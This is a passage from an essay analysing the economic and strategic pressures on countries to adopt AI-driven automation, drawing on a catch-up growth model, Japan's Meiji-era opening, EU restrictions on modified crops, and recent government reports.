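Latham-Proença's model of catch-up growth, the source of the calculator for developing countries mentioned earlier, treats an economy as a set of tasks that either machines or people do:

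$$Y=\left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

Growth speeds up as machines take on a larger share of tasks, because an economy can build more machines much faster than it can raise more workers. In the central scenario, leading economies automate fully over 15 years, with the pace slow at first, then fast, then slow again. They end up growing 18 percent a year. Developing countries follow the same path ten years later.

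Low wages cause part of this delay. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It would save money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity and managers who can reorganise a factory.

The model expresses these disadvantages as a delay in years. If machines are ten times less competitive with local labour than in the leading economies, their cost has to halve about 3.3 times before automation is profitable. With a halving every three years, that takes ten years. Latham-Proença bases the ten-year figure mainly on Comin and Mestieri's records of how earlier technologies spread.

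After 25 years, the delay leaves average income in developing countries at about a fifth of what it would have been without a lag. Most of this result is easy to reconstruct. By year 25, a country that is ten years late has had only as much extra growth as it would otherwise have had by year 15. It has therefore missed ten years of growth at the fastest rate. If automation raises growth from 2 to 18 percent a year, the country misses 16 percentage points in each of those years, and its income relative to the no-lag level is

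$$e^{-0.16\times 10}\approx 0.20$$

Latham-Proença estimates that adopting AI one year sooner would be worth $42.6 trillion today to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. A country that never adopted AI would do worse than one that adopted it ten years late. Once other countries had fully automated, the non-adopter's income would fall about 15 percent further each year behind what it would have been had the country adopted AI without delay.

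Latham-Proença considers the objection that growth hardly matters if poor countries can import very cheap electric cars and pills that cure every disease. One reply is that poor people could not afford many of the new goods. Another is that the model measures income against what faster adoption would have brought. Latham-Proença expects everyone to gain enormously in the end, so a country with a fifth of the income it could have had may still be much richer than it is today.

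The model leaves out trade, but the growth-over-σ rule gives a rough estimate of its effect. If a country produces a fifth of what it could have, its exports are scarcer and sell for more. If σ is 4 and every good can cross borders, their price relative to everything people buy is higher by a factor of the fourth root of 5, or about 1.5. The country's income is then 30 percent of the no-lag level instead of 20. If traded goods make up only 30 percent of what the country uses, its income is 23 percent of that level. Latham-Proença also expects trade to help mainly through minerals and tourism, and doubts that garment-making in Ethiopia would become more viable.

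These results depend on robots taking over most physical work. Latham-Proença concedes that if robots don't, poor countries could specialise in that work and the argument would matter much less. The assumption that late adopters eventually automate fully may also be too optimistic, since many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity or computers.

The pressure would be far weaker if AI had only the modest effects that most economists expect. In the OECD's central scenario, even the countries that gain most from adopting AI are only about 10 percent richer after ten years. Voters might forgo a gain of that size for a policy they valued, but they would be less likely to forgo four-fifths of their possible income, especially if people in a neighbouring country received the full amount.

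### Why Japan gave up its restraint

Japan gave up two kinds of restraint in the nineteenth century, first on foreign trade and then on industrial methods. Poverty does not explain the first change, since a severe famine in the 1830s did not lead the shogunate, Japan's military government, to open the ports. But in 1842 the shogunate relaxed its order to fire on foreign ships after hearing how badly China was doing in the Opium War against Britain.

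Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four American warships in July 1853 and returned with a larger fleet in early 1854. The shogunate then signed a treaty that let American ships use two ports. It signed a commercial treaty in 1858, after the American negotiator Townsend Harris warned that British and French fleets might come and demand worse terms.

Adopting Western methods was more of a choice. Military defeat seems to have been a stronger motive than falling income. Opening the ports raised Japan's average real income by up to 8 or 9 percent, and the country's most determined reformers came from domains that had lost battles. British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries destroyed the Chōshū domain's coastal guns in 1864. Both domains had resisted foreigners, but they later bought foreign weapons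 and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868.

The slogan of Japan's new Meiji government was "rich country, strong army". In 1873 Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, told its leaders that powerful states respected international law only when it suited them. Ōkubo Toshimichi, one of the most powerful ministers, argued in 1874 that a country's strength depends on the wealth of its people, which depends on how much they produce. For Ōkubo, giving up income mattered partly because it also weakened the country.

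This is good evidence for lost position as a motive, with two reservations. First, the reformers were samurai, a warrior class naturally concerned with security. Farmers and merchants had little say, and some of them may have cared more about income. Second, Japan faced foreign fleets that had already used force. An economy that forgoes AI might trade for decades with partners that never threaten it, and its defence ministry would then find it harder to make the case for automation.

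### Modified crops in the European Union

The European Union has practiced similar restraint since the late 1990s. Its farmers grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU let member states ban farmers from growing such crops, and more than half did. Yet the EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soymeal a year, most of it for livestock feed, and mostly from countries where nearly all soy is genetically modified.

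By a rough estimate, Europe loses little income by forgoing modified seeds. Farming produces a little over 1 percent of the EU's income. If modified seeds would have made the whole sector 10 percent more productive, a generous assumption because many crops have no modified variety, Europe forgoes somewhat more than 0.1 percent of its income. In the catch-up model, a ten-year delay in adopting AI costs 80 percent of income, several hundred times as much.

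Trade also removes what would probably be the strongest opposition, because pig and poultry farmers can buy modified feed even though the EU's crop farmers do not grow it. At a price of, say, €400 a tonne, the imported soy costs €12 billion a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the EU's income but a large expense for these livestock farmers. If the EU also banned imports of modified soy, they would have to compete for a much smaller supply and would have a strong reason to fight the ban.

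The case shows that a restraint can last for decades when people can import what they decline to produce. It provides little help in telling the three motives apart, because all of them are weak here. European incomes have not fallen because of the policy, the forgone income is small, and soybeans offer no military advantage. Many European shoppers also dislike modified food, which gives farmers less reason to want the seeds.

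Even so, the restraint is loosening. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to exempt gene-edited plants from most of the rules on modified crops if their changes could also arise naturally or through ordinary breeding. Plants with larger changes would stay under the old rules, and member states could still ban growing them. Supporters argued that the exemption would make European farming more competitive and less dependent on imports. Restraint had not made Europe's farmers poorer, so the pressure to loosen the rules fits forgone income best, with some concern about position.

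### Do voters want more income or a lead?

Governments may worry about relative position because voters do. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim tested this in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans. They varied whether a trade policy helped or hurt the United States and its trading partner, and compared support for each version.

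Americans gave more weight to their own country's gains than to the total gain for both countries, as one would expect from people who care about income. But some respondents, especially those who saw countries as competitors, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both. They liked the policy partly because it gave their country a lead.

This finding does not show how much income people would give up for a lead, because the United States gained under both policies. People in a small country that has never led may also feel differently from Americans, whose country is the most powerful in the world.

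Voters who see an automated trading partner pulling ahead might blame trade instead of their own country's restraint, and demand that their government restrict trade. If they succeeded, the economy would lose the cheap imports that made restraint affordable, which would strengthen the case for automating at home.

### What officials say today

The arguments governments already make for adopting AI give some idea of which losses they expect to sway people. These arguments are weaker evidence of governments' own motives, since officials choose arguments they think will persuade.

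The World Bank comes closest to arguing purely from forgone income. According to its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. An economy that grows 2 percent a year becomes about seven times larger in a century. Taken literally, the claim means it could do that in ten years, which takes growth of about 22 percent a year.

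The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a lifeline that developing countries should seize, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The report the Bank was launching, *World Development Report 2026* (2026), adds that countries can benefit without building giant models of their own, but must also adapt imported AI tools to local languages and institutions. A restraining economy refuses to use AI in this way. The Bank also has a secondary concern about power, and warns against depending too heavily on a single supplier.

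In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers considers both the income countries forgo without AI and their position relative to other countries. It asks whether AI could separate leaders from laggards as the Industrial Revolution did, and concludes that AI could significantly raise the GDP of countries that embrace it. The estimates it collects range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent. The Council mostly leaves out AI that could do everything people do, though it cites a 2001 calculation in which such AI makes the economy grow 45 percent a year.

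Much of the paper, however, is about which countries are ahead. It ranks them by investment, performance and use of AI, and describes a strategy of American "dominance" through technology exports. It also presents Europe as a warning, because the EU's share of world GDP fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. But that decline was only relative, since world output more than tripled in that time and the EU's own output must have grown by at least half.

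The Council of Economic Advisers also has a reason to encourage other countries to adopt AI, because many would buy it from American companies. An argument about forgone income can therefore serve a government that mainly wants to stay ahead. In April the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) again compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and repeated the goal of American dominance.

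European officials also worry about both losses, but they see Europe as already behind. On November 30, 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan for using AI in European industry. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports the plan's warning that Europe risks falling further behind without immediate action. Snabe says Europe has 12 to 18 months to gain momentum, and he wants to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from under 5 percent to 15 percent by 2030, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026).

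Some of the plan's arguments concern income Europe could earn or services it could provide. Europe lacks about 1.2 million doctors, nurses and midwives, and robots could take over some of the work in hospitals. Others concern control. Bracy, in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*, quotes a warning that without European AI for robots, European factories "will run on models and platforms developed outside of Europe". The fear is that foreign suppliers would have power over the factories, even though relying on them would not make the factories less productive.

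Europe already depends heavily on foreign AI. Between 70 and 80 percent of Europeans use American models, according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and Europe only 2, according to figures from Snabe's plan reported in *追赶中美只剩12至18个月？* (2026) by the Chinese news site 观察者网. If income were the only concern, Europe could buy the best foreign models and lose little, because most of the gain comes from using AI. Spending heavily to build its own models makes more sense as protection against pressure from suppliers.

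Most of these official arguments are that a country that holds back will miss a large gain or that others will get ahead. Few are that it would become poorer than it is today, so people in economies that forgo automation will probably hear the same arguments even while cheap imports are raising their incomes.

### Great powers and protected states

A great power cannot leave its defence to anyone else, so it has the strongest reason to worry about relative position. In the earlier defence example, a rival that started equal was 29 times richer after 25 years. Few governments would accept that, even if their citizens were satisfied with their incomes. A great power would probably automate its armed forces and their suppliers first. It might then find it hard to keep the same technology out of civilian firms, since military suppliers and civilian firms often use the same chips, software and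 engineers.

But great powers are also best placed to remove this pressure by agreement. If only two or three of them could threaten one another, they could agree to restrain themselves without involving other countries. They would need a way to detect cheating, and the temptation to cheat would grow with the advantage it brought.

Restraint does much less to change the security of a small state that another country protects. Suppose the small state produces 1 percent as much as its protector, and only the protector automates. After 25 years of growth at 18 percent a year, the alliance produces about 1 percent less than if both had automated. The small state has fallen far behind its neighbours, but its enemies still face an alliance that is almost as strong.

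Such a state would mainly feel the loss of income. Its firms may be able to move to an automated country next door, and so may its young people if they already speak the language. People in a small country are also more likely than those in a large one to compare their pay with foreigners' pay, because many have relatives who work abroad. Dividends from foreign AI shares could reduce this pressure.

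But a country that relies on others for protection depends on them to keep their word. *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026), from the ICDS, a defence research centre in Estonia, argues that countries that adopt new military technology gain an advantage over those that fall behind, as drones in Ukraine illustrate. It warns that Europe risks trailing in military AI. Estonia, a small NATO member bordering Russia, has good reason to want strong forces of its own in case its allies are slow to help.

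In return for protection, a protector may also insist that its allies' forces use AI that works with its own. It could offer better access to chips and markets to allies that adopt its technology. The United States already leads a partnership on AI supply chains called Pax Silica, whose members include Japan and Qatar. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that these countries have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 average since late 2022. This is weak evidence about AI, because the countries differ in many other ways, but it could still appeal to an ally that is holding back.
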